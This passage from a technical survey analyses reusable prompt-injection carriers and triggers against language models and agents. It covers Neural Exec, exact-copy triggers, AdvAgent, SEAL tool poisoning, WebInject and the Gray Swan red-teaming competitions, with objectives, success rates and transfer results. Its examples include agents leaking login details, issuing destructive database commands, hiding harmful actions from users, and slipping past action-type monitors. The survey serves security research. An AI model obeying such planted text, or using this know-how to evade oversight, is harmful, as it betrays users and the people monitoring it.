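The 91% is good evidence that a carrier can work with payloads that weren't used to find it, since the carrier stayed the same while the payload changed from case to case. The exact figure is less certain because a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, judged whether each answer fulfilled the payload, using a prompt the team had tuned by hand on 20 examples. Success included partial cases, in which the model carried out both the payload and the user's task. An attacker might prefer those, because the user still gets the expected answer. The comparison also favors the learned carriers, because the search fitted each of them to one model,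 while the twelve handwritten ones were meant for general use.

Fitting the carriers to one model limits how well they work on others. The carrier found on OpenChat 3.5 did worse than the best handwritten one on two of the three other open models. Pasquini and colleagues got better transfer by starting the search from a handwritten carrier instead of random tokens. The resulting carriers were slightly less successful on the models they were optimized for, but the one for OpenChat beat the handwritten carriers by 170% on the other open models. Starting from ordinary language seems to keep the search near wording that many models respond to, instead of letting it drift towards one model's quirks.

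Fine-tuning didn't remove the weakness. A carrier found on the original Mistral-7B still outperformed the best handwritten one on five popular models that other developers had fine-tuned from Mistral-7B. A company that builds its product on an open model may therefore be vulnerable to carriers that an attacker found on the public version.

### Getting through document retrieval

Many applications use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They split documents into chunks, compute an embedding of each chunk (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and give the model only the chunks whose embeddings are closest to that of the user's question. This can accidentally defeat an injection by splitting it across chunks or by leaving out the chunk that contains it.

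Pasquini and colleagues accounted for these hazards in the search. They allowed no line breaks in the carrier, because splitting software tends to cut there, and they favored carriers that barely changed the embedding of the surrounding passage. They ran a simulated retrieval system 500 times for each setting. With chunks of 500 characters, the usual default, the complete attack reached the model's input 80% of the time on average.

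The 80% figure measures how often the attack reached the model; the test didn't check whether the model then followed it. If the two were independent, the overall success rate would be about 0.80 × 0.91, or 73%. The simulation also made the attack easier by placing it inside the paragraph that belonged to the user's question. An attacker who had to guess what users would ask would get fewer attacks through. The handwritten carriers survived less often, mostly because of their line breaks. An attacker could delete those, so this gap has more to do with formatting than with learning.

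The team also tried one complete attack on a live service, HuggingChat, by placing a harmless payload on Pasquini's home page. When a user asked the chatbot's web search about Pasquini, it gave the answer specified in the payload. The team had searched for the carrier using Mixtral-8x7B, but it also worked on the other chat models the service offered. The carrier transferred better here than in the systematic test, but this trial involved only one page and one payload.

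### Unlike carriers with the same effect

The most important finding in *Neural Exec* for recognizing these attacks is that two carriers for Mistral-7B had the same average score but shared only 5% of their tokens, or one token out of 20. Pasquini and colleagues found both carriers with the same method, data and allowance of 15 tokens before the payload and 5 after. Only the random seed differed, which also gave the searches different starting points.

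Two more carriers, one with 5 tokens before the payload and 15 after, the other with 30 before and 10 after, reached the same score and again looked quite different. An attacker can therefore get a new carrier by changing the seed, the length, or how the tokens are split around the payload. Similarly, image classifiers retrained on known universal perturbations were still vulnerable to new ones.

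Four examples on one model show that the search can find different strings, but they are too few to tell whether dozens or millions of such carriers exist. Pasquini and colleagues call for more research before drawing firm conclusions. But a list of recorded strings fails if the next search yields even one that isn't on it.

The learned carriers shared few tokens but had some features in common. Across models and seeds, they often contained scraps of programming syntax, especially the marks that open or close a comment or a bracket. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that these cause the model to disregard the preceding text, much as a handwritten carrier does in words. The carriers also contained strings resembling the chat template markers that show where an instruction begins. The team had excluded the exact markers from the search, which found approximations instead. This fits the later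 evidence from Edelman and colleagues that models infer who is speaking partly from formatting.

The patterns were general enough for Pasquini and colleagues to write a new carrier by hand, and it beat the twelve older ones on all the models tested. It succeeded about five times as often as the older carriers on the version of GPT-4 then behind ChatGPT, even though the researchers did not have that model's weights. Knowledge gained through white-box access can therefore be useful against a closed model even when the learned string itself is not.

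### Making a model copy the payload exactly

Much of the text that agents write goes to other software, which will reject a command with a misplaced bracket. Liang, Li and Yu (2024), in *Universal and Context-Independent Triggers for Precise Control of LLM Outputs*, set a stricter test for this reason. Their payload is the very text that the attacker wants the model to write, and the attack succeeds only if the model reproduces it. Their objective is

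min over X_trigger of Σ_d L( X_trigger1 ⊕ Y_adv ⊕ X_trigger2 | d ),

where ⊕ joins pieces of text, the two triggers are the halves of the carrier, Y_adv is the payload, and L is the model's average loss per token when it has to write Y_adv. Each case d supplies a different context and a different Y_adv.

They built the cases from ordinary instruction data by cutting the user's message at a random point, inserting the attack there and replacing the correct answer. The replacement was a wrong answer to the same question, an irrelevant answer in the right format, or the answer from an unrelated conversation. The last type forces the model to copy, because nothing else in the prompt could lead it to that text. Half of the data used JSON, a machine-readable format. They used 5,000 cases for training, 1,600 for validation and 800 for testing.

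On the test cases, the carrier for Qwen-2 7B made the model output only the exact payload 67.8% of the time, and the one for Llama-3.1 8B did so 54.1% of the time. A single handwritten instruction to ignore everything else and output the text that follows worked about 12% of the time on both models. These figures are more reliable than the 91% for Neural Exec because scoring them didn't require a judge, though one plain sentence is a weak baseline.

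Almost all of the handwritten instruction's successes came in JSON cases. On Qwen-2 7B, it worked in 23.4% of the JSON cases and none of the plain-text ones. Liang and colleagues think a model that must answer in a certain format will readily pick up text already in that format. The learned carrier depended much less on the format, succeeding in 72.6% of JSON cases and 63.1% of plain-text ones. It also worked anywhere in the user's message, although its success rate was about 10 percentage points higher near the end.

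Exact copying matters when the payload is a command. In one example, an application asked the model to turn a customer's request into a database query, and the injected payload was a command that would erase the last name of every customer with a recorded phone number. The model returned that command character for character. A tool call is also text in a fixed format, so a carrier that can make a model copy anything could in principle make an agent issue any call. Liang and colleagues draw this conclusion but did not test it on an agent.

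They withheld their triggers on the grounds that anyone who obtained one could use it without any skill in prompt injection. With a retargetable carrier, one person can run the search and another can pick the goal. Withholding the triggers also prevents other researchers from checking whether they still work on current models. Pasquini and colleagues, by contrast, published both their triggers and their code.

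### Uneven transfer within model families

Liang and colleagues then ran each carrier unchanged on related models. The last column also counts answers that begin with the exact payload and continue with other text.

| Model tested | Learned carrier, exact copy | Handwritten instruction, exact copy | Learned carrier, exact copy at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen-2 7B (searched on)** | 67.8% | 11.8% | 71.6% |
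| Qwen-2 57B | 16.8% | 7.3% | 20.5% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 12.9% | 5.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 48.8% | 13.0% | 54.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 44.2% | 10.5% | 51.4% |
| **Llama-3.1 8B (searched on)** | 54.1% | 11.9% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 27.0% | 11.0% | 33.9% |
| Llama-3 70B | 41.4% | 12.8% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 22.4% | 6.1% | 56.7% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 13.3% | 11.0% | 17.6% |

The Qwen carrier transferred well to the next generation (48.8% on Qwen-2.5 7B) but poorly to larger models of its own generation (12.9% on Qwen-2 72B). The Llama carrier did better on the older 70B model than on the older 8B one, so size doesn't consistently hinder transfer. Liang and colleagues suspect that related models share training data, or that developers start a new version from an old one's weights. They tested neither idea, and neither explains the results for both families.

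The measured success rate also depends on whether the answer must contain only the payload. Llama-3.1 70B gave an exact copy in only 22.4% of cases, but its answer began with a correct copy in 56.7%, so it often kept writing after the payload. Software that reads the first complete command and ignores the rest would have acted on those answers too. On some JSON cases, the learned carrier did worse than the handwritten sentence. With Llama-3 70B, it produced exact copies 19.4% of the time, compared with 25.3% for the handwritten sentence.

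### From text to actions

Both studies scored text, needed access to the model weights, and used open models from 2023 and 2024, nearly all of them small. Later work has filled some of these gaps, but seldom all of them in one experiment.

Hofer and colleagues applied the layout of Neural Exec to AgentDojo, which scores an agent's actions instead of its text. Their reusable GCG attack keeps the same prefix and suffix around a changing goal, and the search adds up the loss over cases that differ in the user's task, the surroundings and the goal. Optimizing for a plain sentence in which the agent announces that it will do what the attacker wants worked better than optimizing for the exact tool call in JSON. They point out that the tool names and call format are already in the agent's context. The prefix and suffix therefore don't need to supply them.

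This attack succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, far below the 91% for Neural Exec. Some of the gap must come from the harder task, since an agent has to pick the right tool and fill in the right details. But the models, prompts and scoring also differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap the task explains.

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, argue that the usual objective is part of the problem because it rewards signs of compliance, and a model can agree to a request but still make the wrong tool call. Their system, AutoInject, rewards successful actions instead. It uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write suffixes, and needs only to query the agent under attack. Almost every early suffix fails and earns no reward, so this reward alone gives the training no direction. A second model therefore compares each new suffix with the best one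 so far and gives credit to whichever seems closer to working.

On AgentDojo, AutoInject reached 58.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best handwritten template. On GPT-5-nano, the figures were 11.5% and 1.6%. AutoInject also reached 21.9% on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, where the templates failed.

These numbers show that an attacker no longer needs the weights to search effectively against commercial models, but not that the result is retargetable. Chen and colleagues train separately for each pair of user task and attacker's goal, with up to 260 queries per pair, or nearly 247,000 for the full benchmark of 949 pairs. Most of this is the K × C of fixed attacks, although they also report that some suffixes carry over to tasks and models not used in training.

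A Neural Exec carrier has worked on a consumer product. *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, published in April 2026 by RSAC, which organizes a large security conference, reports that researchers including Pasquini combined such a carrier with a way past Apple's content filters and hijacked the language model built into Apple's devices in 76 of 100 random prompts. According to the companion article, *Rotten Apples*, each prompt joined a random application task to a Wikipedia paragraph and an offensive string that the model had to display. The article also reports that a new payload required no new carrier. RSAC told Apple in October 2025, and Apple released protections in March 2026 with iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4.

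The Apple result extends the 2024 findings to a newer model whose weights, as far as RSAC knows, users can't read. But the test's payloads were less varied than Alpaca's instructions. Each told the model to output a given string, so the test was closer to that of Liang and colleagues than to the original Neural Exec evaluation.

### Merging carriers found in different contexts

Neural Exec averages over its cases from the first step. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead finds a separate trigger for each context and then merges the triggers into one.

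Many agents now connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard under which each tool's provider writes the description that the model reads. In a tool poisoning attack, a malicious provider can, for example, offer a tool that supposedly repairs garbled text and state in the description that the agent should use it whenever such text appears. The attacker then plants a garbled string, the trigger, where another tool will retrieve it.

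Zhou and colleagues first found that a simple version of this attack becomes less effective as a task goes on. They gave agents a task of 20 rounds and planted the string in a different round each time. Qwen-2.5-7B ignored it from the beginning. The much larger Qwen-2.5-72B sometimes called the malicious tool when the string appeared in early rounds, but almost never did in later ones. But when the researchers started Qwen-2.5-7B's reasoning with words to the effect that the text was corrupted, it called the malicious tool about 90% of the time in every round. The model could act on the garbled text, but in a long history it didn't start reasoning about the text on its own.

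SEAL therefore looks for a string that makes the model write that opening thought unprompted. For each context C_j, the first stage minimizes

L_j(z) = − log P( opening thought | C_j with trigger z ) + λ · L_ppl(z),

where L_ppl is large for strings that look unnatural to a language model and λ sets how much this counts. The contexts come from different rounds of several invented tasks that resemble what a user might ask. The outcome is a set of local triggers, each good in its own context and possibly useless elsewhere.

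The second stage begins with the local trigger that has the best average score across all contexts. At each position in the string, it tries tokens similar to those the local triggers have there, and keeps a replacement only if the average score rises. It starts with the positions where the gradients from different contexts point in similar directions, because a replacement there is more likely to help in every context. Without this ordering, success on Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 75.0% to 55.8%.

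With the first stage alone, the triggers failed completely on several tasks for Qwen-2.5-7B because of the overfitting one would expect from searching in a single context. Adding the second stage, merging, raised the success rate or left it unchanged in every comparison that Zhou and colleagues report. They did not compare SEAL with a search that averages over all contexts from the start, as Neural Exec does, so it is unclear whether finding local triggers first works any better.

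The overall gain over the simple attack depended heavily on the model. Zhou and colleagues tested seven scenarios, for a total of 52 runs if each round in which the trigger could appear is counted separately. Across these runs, the version with garbled text succeeded 75% of the time on Qwen-2.5-7B, against about 8% for the simple attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded 90% of the time, against 73% for the simple attack. The success rates for single scenarios are unreliable because some scenarios had as few as five runs.

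SEAL's trigger is universal over contexts and rounds, but it has not been shown to be universal over payloads. The tool the attacker wants the agent to call stays fixed, and the opening thought is chosen to lead to that tool. A different target would need a different thought, and therefore a new search. However, the attacker runs the malicious tool and could presumably change what it does with the data it receives without changing the trigger. Zhou and colleagues measured only whether the agent called the tool.

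Their transfer results look more worrying than those of Hofer and colleagues, whose GCG attacks hardly ever worked on GPT-5. Zhou and colleagues searched only on the two small open models, but report that the garbled-text version remained effective on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. What the attacker controls probably explains much of the difference. An agent has to read tool descriptions to do its work, and a tool for repairing damaged text looks useful when damaged text appears. An attacker who controls only a comment on a web page has no such description to use.

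## A web-agent attack whose target is changed by text substitution

Most experiments on learned carriers scored the text a model wrote rather than what an agent did. In *AdvAgent*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested replaceable targets on an agent that operates web pages. They took attacks that had already worked, replaced the target's name with another and reran them.

### What controllability requires

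A web agent picks one action at a time. Xu and colleagues write an action as (o, r, e), where o is the operation, such as typing, r is its argument, such as the words to type, and e is the page element, such as a search box. If the user asks for Microsoft shares, the agent should type "Microsoft" into the box for the stock's name. The attacker wants

a_adv = (o, r_adv, e),

which is the same operation on the same element with a different argument, such as "NVIDIA".

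The attacker can edit the page's HTML but has no access to the agent's software or the model's weights. Editing the HTML takes more control than leaving a comment. Xu and colleagues have in mind a dishonest site developer, or a compromised software library that an honest developer has built into the site.

They place two constraints on the altered HTML, h_adv. The page must look exactly as it did before, so that a user notices nothing. The attack must also be controllable, which means that a deterministic function D can turn a successful attack on one target into an attack on another:

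h′_adv = D(h_adv, r_adv, r′_adv).

D finds the old target in the HTML and replaces it with the new one. Changing the target from NVIDIA to Apple requires no new search and no further contact with the agent. A short program could do this for a list of a thousand names, so c, the work needed to make each new payload, falls to almost nothing.

By definition, a retargetable attack's target is easy to change, in this case by replacing a word, but only an experiment can show whether the agent will obey the new version.

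### Training a model to write the injections

AdvAgent uses a small language model, the prompter, to write an injection for each page. To collect training data, the team had GPT-4 draft ten injections for each training task, with a placeholder where the target would go. They tried the drafts on the agent and sorted them into successes and failures. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B in two stages, first to imitate the successes and then to prefer successes to failures. The second stage raised the average success rate from 69.5% to 97.5%. In one pair of injections, changing a single pronoun was enough to turn a failure into a success.

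The placeholder keeps the target out of the text that the prompter generates, so the surrounding words can't refer to NVIDIA in particular. This is a simpler way to separate carrier from payload than Neural Exec's averaging. But the prompter generates a new injection for each page, so an attacker who reuses the prompter across pages can reuse each injection only across targets on the same page.

Xu and colleagues attacked SeeAct, an agent that uses a screenshot to describe its next action and then matches the description to an element in the HTML. Since the hidden text leaves the screenshot unchanged, it can influence the agent only through the HTML. They chose 440 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites, in four domains where a wrong action could do harm: finance, medicine, housing and cooking. They used 240 for training and 200 for testing.

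Xu and colleagues scored individual steps because web agents at the time seldom completed whole tasks. They counted an attack as successful only if the operation, argument and element all matched the attacker's choice. An attack could therefore count as successful if the agent typed the wrong stock's name, even if the agent then failed to buy that stock.

### Success before and after a change of target

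The first row below gives the success rate of AdvAgent's injections on the test tasks, with GPT-4V as the agent's model. The other rows start from injections that had already succeeded in that test.

| Test | Finance | Medicine | Housing | Cooking | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 100.0% | 94.4% | 97.6% | 98.0% | 97.5% |
| New target | 100.0% | 93.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.5% |
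| Different page field | 98.0% | 94.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Different position | 26.0% | 82.0% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 71.0% |
| Moved to Gemini 1.5 | 0.0% | 60.0% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |

The 98.5% success rate on new targets counts only injections that worked on their original target, so it is not directly comparable to the original success rate of 97.5%. A fresh injection has about a 96% chance (0.975 × 0.985) of working on its original target and then on a new one. In medicine the chance is about 89%. The 98.5% figure is relevant to an attacker who has already tested an injection on the same agent and found that it works.

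When the team trained and tested the attack on Gemini 1.5 instead, it succeeded 99.8% of the time, and all the retargeted attacks worked. The paper doesn't say how many substitute targets each attack had or how much they differed from the originals, so the test may have been easy.

Moving the hidden text to another field of the page's code made little difference. Moving it from after the element the agent was expected to choose to before that element had a much larger effect, especially in finance, where success fell from 100% to 26.0%. The finance attacks had still worked every time with a new target, so their carriers evidently depended far more on position than on the name in the payload.

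Xu and colleagues also tested three defenses that change only the agent's prompt. One encloses the user's request between random strings, another warns the agent about injections, and the third places the request between two similar prompts. On Gemini 1.5, the attack succeeded 89.8%, 88.8% and 89.8% of the time against these defenses, respectively, compared with 99.8% without them. Almost all of the decline came from finance, where success fell to between 57.2% and 65.6%. In housing and cooking it stayed at 100%.

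### Same action, different argument

The introduction to *AdvAgent* describes switching between companies or between actions, but the formal definition and the tests cover only changes to an action's argument. SeeAct was already going to type a stock's name, and the injection changed which name it typed. In another example, the user asks about the side effects of Tylenol and the agent searches for those of aspirin. The results don't show that the same injection could make the agent change a password or send an email.

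*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) distinguishes control-flow hijacking, in which the attacker makes the agent take arbitrary actions outside the user's task, from outcome manipulation, in which the agent stays on the task but the attacker influences the result. The paper likens outcome manipulation to an attack on an ordinary program that alters a value without adding new steps. AdvAgent fits the description of outcome manipulation.

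The attack can therefore be retargeted only narrowly, much like the reading-comprehension triggers of Wallace and colleagues. It could still do a lot of damage, because an attacker who wants to push up a share price could target any of the thousands of stocks whose names fit in the box. The attack may also be harder to notice than a hijacking. Typing a stock's name into the correct box is the kind of action the user wanted, so a monitor that looks for unusual kinds of action would not flag it. To catch the attack, the monitor would have to compare the name with the user's request.

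### Retargeting without transfer

For the transfer test, Xu and colleagues took 25 successful attacks on GPT-4V from each of the four domains and ran them on Gemini 1.5. Of the 100 attacks, 18 worked, including 15 of the 25 in medicine but only 3 of the 75 in the other domains.

Injections from a prompter trained on Gemini 1.5's responses succeeded almost every time, so Gemini 1.5 was not a harder target than GPT-4V. The transferred attacks must have failed because the prompter had fitted their carriers to GPT-4V.

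Successful injections thus kept working 98.5% of the time when the target changed and 18.0% when the model changed. Success at retargeting, which changes the payload but keeps the model, implies little about success at transfer, which uses the same payload on a different model. A carrier can work with any company's name and still rely on quirks of GPT-4V. The reusable GCG attacks of Hofer and colleagues were likewise retargetable but transferred poorly, while SEAL's trigger transferred but was tied to one malicious tool.

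A defender who switched from GPT-4V to Gemini 1.5 would have stopped most of the existing injections. An attacker could then train a new prompter on Gemini 1.5, which would take the large effort C again, but after that each new target would again take almost no extra effort.

### Triggers for many pages with one preset action

AdvAgent keeps the page fixed and changes the target. Other attacks on web agents work across many requests, pages or screens, but each has a single preset goal.

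In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le attacked a Llama-3.1-8B agent that reads a page's accessibility tree, a simplified text version of the page. For each of five real websites, they searched for one trigger using 25 user instructions and tested it on 200 instructions. On every site, the agent took the preset action, such as clicking a particular advertisement or closing the tab, at least 83% of the time.

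Making one trigger work across many pages proved harder. The researchers optimized a trigger on copies of eight login pages to make the agent send the user's login details to an outsider, and it worked on seven of them. When they tested it on 11 other login pages, the agent leaked both the username and the password on three, and at least one of the two on six. The samples are small, but the drop from seven in eight to three in 11 suggests that eight pages were too few to produce a trigger that works on login pages in general.

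Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that each trigger produces only the output it was optimized for. Finding a trigger took several hours with standard settings and less than an hour with a better starting point. An hour per goal may be practical for an attacker with only a few goals, but text substitution is much faster for a thousand. The triggers also failed on the two other open models the team tried, so these attacks were universal across instructions but neither retargetable nor transferable.

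Many of their failures came from instructions with only one obvious action, such as clicking the site's logo to return to the homepage. The model's preference for the correct action was probably too strong for the trigger to override. AdvAgent avoids this difficulty because it doesn't change the operation or the element that the user's task requires. Its high success rate may therefore come partly from how little the agent has to deviate from the correct action.

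Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025), in *WebInject*, attacked agents that look at a screenshot of the page. They add a faint perturbation δ to the page's pixels, chosen to minimize

Σ_p Σ_d Σ_H − log Pr( a* | p, S_d(δ), H ).

Here p is a user's request, d is a type of monitor, H is a history of earlier actions, and S_d(δ) is the screenshot that monitor d produces from the perturbed page. The screenshot depends on d because each type of monitor alters colors differently. The target action a* is the same in every term, as in the adversarial patch.

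On five open models, the perturbations produced the chosen action, a click at a random point, 96.3–97.5% of the time. When a language model reworded the user's request, the rate was still 87–96%. Wang and colleagues then optimized perturbations for nine other actions on one of the models, including typing, scrolling and pressing a keyboard shortcut, and succeeded at least 97.6% of the time with each.

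WebInject can pursue a much wider range of goals than AdvAgent, but each goal needs its own optimization, which requires the model's weights and ran for 2,500 steps in these experiments. AdvAgent covers a narrow range of goals but can switch between them with almost no extra work. Wang and colleagues did not test whether WebInject's perturbations transfer to closed models.

An attack that forces a preset output can fail even when the attacker's goal never changes. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that many agents label the elements on a page and have the model answer with a label. Suppose an attacker optimizes a product photo to make the model answer "click 3". If the site reorders its listings and the product becomes number 7, the agent clicks on somebody else's product.

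Their own attack, WebMirage, simulates different arrangements of the page during the search and uses the correct label for each. On arrangements seen in the search, it succeeded 85.4–96.2% of the time, compared with 16.6–18.4% for Chameleon, an earlier attack they adapted to produce one fixed click command. The gap can't be due to the labels alone, because Han and colleagues also limited the optimization to the words the agent's software turns into a click. WebMirage is still a fixed attack, since its only goal is to make the agent choose the attacker's item. But the model must find the item's current label in its input, much as it must find the goal in a Neural Exec payload.

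### Genesis and later models

*Genesis* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) explicitly requires that an attack pattern for web agents accept a new malicious argument without a new optimization. It also keeps AdvAgent's restriction to the argument. Genesis stores attack strategies in a library, as descriptions or as code. For each new task, a language model looks up relevant strategies, combines or alters them based on how well they have worked, and writes an injection. The paper doesn't report a separate test of changing a successful attack's target, so the evidence that substitution works still comes from Xu and colleagues.

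Genesis does provide a second measurement of AdvAgent. Zhang and colleagues ran it against SeeAct with newer models on 600 test tasks and counted a success if any of ten attempts worked:

| Model behind SeeAct | AdvAgent | Genesis, no library at the start | Genesis, library from training tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 44.5% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.0% | 36.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5 | 20.0% | 19.3% | 24.0% |

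Even with ten attempts, AdvAgent's success rate was far below the 97.5% that Xu and colleagues reported on GPT-4V. Better models are one likely reason, since the success rate fell steadily from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The test tasks also differed, and researchers who run a competing method as a baseline may not tune it as carefully as its inventors did.

Zhang and colleagues also moved strategy libraries between models. A library built with GPT-4o gave a success rate of 41.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 21.5% on GPT-5. Both rates were higher than with no library but lower than with a library built on the same model, so some of the knowledge carried over, though it added only about two percentage points on GPT-5. This kind of transfer is less demanding than the one AdvAgent failed at, because Genesis wrote new injections for the new model and could learn from its responses, whereas Xu and colleagues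 moved finished injections unchanged.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. In *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an agent running on GPT-4o clicked on malicious buttons and links in web pages 74.6% of the time, while one running on GPT-6.1 Sol did so 4.1% of the time. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), old injections replayed against newer agents succeeded on at most 4% of tasks, though attacks adapted to each agent succeeded far more often. Nobody has yet repeated AdvAgent's substitution test on current models.

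## Attack templates reused across tasks and models

Most of the carriers described so far came from computer searches, but people can also write reusable ones in ordinary language. Gray Swan AI, a security company, hosted two public competitions that paid participants to attack AI agents. The competitions collected tens of thousands of successful attacks, and the company later tested how well the winning attacks worked on other goals and models.

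### A template with a blank for the goal

The first competition ran from March 8 to April 6, 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded. They attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as medical clerk or shopping assistant. Each job had a target behavior that broke the agent's rules, such as revealing another patient's records. Participants could chat with the agent directly or plant text in material it read. Planted text succeeded 27.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% for direct chat.

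Most successful attacks were specific to one behavior and one model. To find the exceptions, the organizers computed an embedding of every successful single-message attack. They linked two attacks if they targeted different behaviors and their embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. They then selected clusters of linked attacks that covered at least five behaviors and two models.

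One of these attacks is a fixed text with a placeholder where the attacker can insert any harmful request. Sent as a single message, it caused violations in 58% of behaviors on Gemini 1.5 Flash, 50% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 45% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B.

This is good evidence of retargeting, since the paper reports the template's success rate across all the behaviors tested. But it gives rates for only five models, none of them from the Claude family, which resisted attacks best. The sample payload is also a plainly worded harmful request, so the result may be better evidence about jailbreaks than about instructions hidden in a web page.

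The term "human-written" also needs some qualification. A participant told Gray Swan in an interview that Claude had written one successful prompt, a 4,225-word fake system prompt, on request.

Automated judges scored most of the attempts, and some participants exploited these judges. One participant, who had to make an agent write in French against its instructions, got it to repeat the word "week-end" 100 times. The organizers used a stricter judge for later experiments, including those on transfer.

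### A competition limited to indirect injection

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second competition, in which participants could attack only by planting text in something the agent would read, such as an email, a code file or a web page. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, not counting duplicates, against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

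The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every trial run, even those that participants never submitted for judging, so a skilled attacker with a finished template could do much better. But participants saw the whole conversation before writing the injection and knew the exact action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know that much, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

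A low average also hides differences between scenarios. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. These figures describe an older generation of models. Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### What "universal" meant in each competition

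Both papers call some attacks universal, but they define the term differently:

| | 2025 competition | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity needed to link two attacks | above 0.9 | above 0.8 |
| Minimum spread of a cluster | 5 behaviors and 2 models | 3 scenarios |
| Editing between goals | "minimal"; in the example, only the placeholder | one sentence or a few words |

Dziemian and colleagues found five clusters of similar attacks. The largest contains 63 attacks, with an average similarity of 0.92, that succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. All of them present the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, so that the model treats the planted text as privileged commands. The other four clusters cover between three and eight scenarios each. Together the five clusters contain 117 attacks, less than 5% of the 2,679 successful attacks the researchers selected for further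 tests.

The large cluster shows that people can reuse one template for many goals, but not how reliably it works. Twenty-one scenarios and nine models make 189 combinations, and 63 attacks can cover at most a third of them. The paper doesn't report how often participants tried the template and failed. The 2025 template is better evidence of reliability, although its payloads were easier to swap.

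Neither paper counts the words that changed, and similarity is only a rough substitute. The six attacks in the smallest cluster have an average similarity of 0.991, so they must be near copies. Another cluster averages 0.829, which is low enough to allow a good deal of rewriting. The measure probably also detects long carriers more readily than short ones. Changing the payload in a 1,000-word template barely changes the embedding, while the same change in a two-sentence attack could push the similarity below the threshold. Short reusable carriers may therefore be more common than these clusters suggest.

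### Attacks on strong models work on weak ones

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario. They ran all 2,679 on the 13 models and on two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally beaten:

| Model the attacks had beaten | Attacks | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% |
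| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The 2025 competition had shown the same tendency, and attacks transferred better between models from the same developer. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on that competition, Zou said that 15–50% of attacks transfer between models.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that to get past strong safety training, an attack has to exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. Attacks on weak models can rely on simpler tricks. CAISI, the US government center that helped design the analysis, is more cautious in its post *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, calling shared weaknesses a potential explanation.

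One-way transfer can also be explained more simply. Suppose that each attack has a strength, each model has a resistance, and an attack succeeds when its strength exceeds the model's resistance. An attack that beats the most resistant model will then beat all the others, and an attack that only just beats a weak model will fail on stronger ones. This would produce one-way transfer even if the attacks on Opus 4.5 exploited no special kind of weakness. Strictly, this explanation predicts 100% success on weaker models instead of 44–81%. But models respond somewhat randomly, and many attacks that had beaten a model failed when the researchers repeated them on it. For the Claude and GPT models, the success rate on these repeats was at least 50%, so 44–81% on other models may be close to the most one could expect.

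Differences in robustness can't fully explain which attacks transfer between models, though. AdvAgent's injections, which were fitted to GPT-4V, rarely worked on Gemini 1.5, even though Gemini was no harder to attack directly. Participants who switch between several anonymous models have less opportunity to overfit their attacks to one.

The 44–81% range is also less certain than it looks. With only 44 attacks, sampling error is up to about 15 percentage points in either direction. The 44 attacks that succeeded against Opus 4.5 also come from only about a third of the scenarios. If those scenarios were easier, any attack in them would have had a good chance of working on other models, whatever its carrier. Comparing attacks from strong and weak models within the same scenarios would separate the effect of the attack from that of the scenario, but the paper doesn't report this.

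### Who wrote the winning attacks

The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity in the second competition. Four of the five universal clusters, including the largest, came from one person each. So a template's share of the successes partly reflects how often its author chose to use it. Prizes probably encouraged reuse. The 2025 competition paid partly for the number of successes, so anyone with a working template had a reason to try it on every behavior.

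Participants could also adapt an attack that had succeeded on one model for use on another, and Dziemian and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the transfer rates. If someone refined a template on several weak models before using it to beat Opus 4.5, the resulting "Opus attack" was bound to work on the weak models. Similar attacks from different people may not be independent discoveries either, because many participants knew the same published techniques.

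The transfer test used only attacks that had already succeeded at least once, so they are not a random sample of all attempts. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, 45% of the selected attacks worked, compared with 8.5% of all attempts. On Opus 4.5, the figures were 2.5% and 0.5%. The 2.5% includes the 44 attacks that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5. If at least half of these worked again, they account for 22 or more of the roughly 67 successes, and attacks that had originally succeeded against other models worked at most about 1.7% of the time.

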